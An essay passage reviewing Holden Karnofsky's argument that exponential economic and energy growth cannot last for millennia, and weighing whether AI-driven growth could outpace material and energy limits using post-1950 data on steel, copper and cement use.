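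World output is growing 3% a year. At that rate, it would be more than 10^70 times its current size in about 5,500 years. At 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, reaching that size would take about 620 years. If output doubled every month, it would take less than 20 years.

Karnofsky also cites a calculation that energy use growing 2.3% a year, or tenfold every century, would match the Sun's entire output in 1,400 years and that of all the stars in the galaxy in 2,500. At the current growth rate of 1.4% a year, reaching the galaxy's output would take about 4,100 years.

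Karnofsky concludes that growth can't continue at its present pace indefinitely and must slow down, speed up until it hits the limits, or end in a catastrophe. Some readers replied that a problem thousands of years away can wait. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he explains that he tries to look at history as an observer billions of years old would, and to such an observer today's growth has only just begun.

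The argument shows that 2% growth can't last forever, so a forecaster needs a reason to expect it to continue other than its 150-year history. But the argument doesn't establish when it will end. The arithmetic is as consistent with growth fading away over the next thousand years as with an explosion in the 2030s. Karnofsky thinks an explosion is more likely because growth has sped up over the long run, a claim that depends on the ancient data that Garfinkel questioned.

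Nearer limits on energy use matter more for AI-driven growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that energy use could grow about a thousandfold. At its recent growth rate of 1.4% a year, that would take about 500 years. If output grew 30% a year and energy use per unit of output kept falling at its recent pace, it would take 28 years.

### Can value grow without materials?

The usual reply to Karnofsky is that output measures value, not weight. A better song or medicine can be worth more than the old one without using more atoms, so people could keep getting richer without using more material.

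Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, accepts that this is possible in principle and asks how good life would have to become. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy were a person enjoying a whole year of such seconds. At 2% growth, the economy would reach that value in about 9,000 years (Karnofsky gives 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year). After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those lives would have to be 20 billion times better still. He thinks that long before then, people would have found the best ways to arrange matter and growth would have stopped.

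This argument is convincing about the very long run, but it allows for centuries in which value grows much faster than material use. The record since 1950 only partly supports that possibility. Between 1950 and 2015, output grew about elevenfold, while production of iron and steel grew nearly ninefold, copper eightfold and cement 32-fold. A dollar of output therefore took about a fifth less steel and nearly a third less copper in 2015 than in 1950, but almost three times as much cement.

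AI could improve on that record if it mostly added software, advice and research, as the IEA assumes. An expansion in which robots built factories and more robots would worsen the record, because it would need steel, copper, cement and energy from the start. This kind of AI growth is also the most likely to reach 30% a year.
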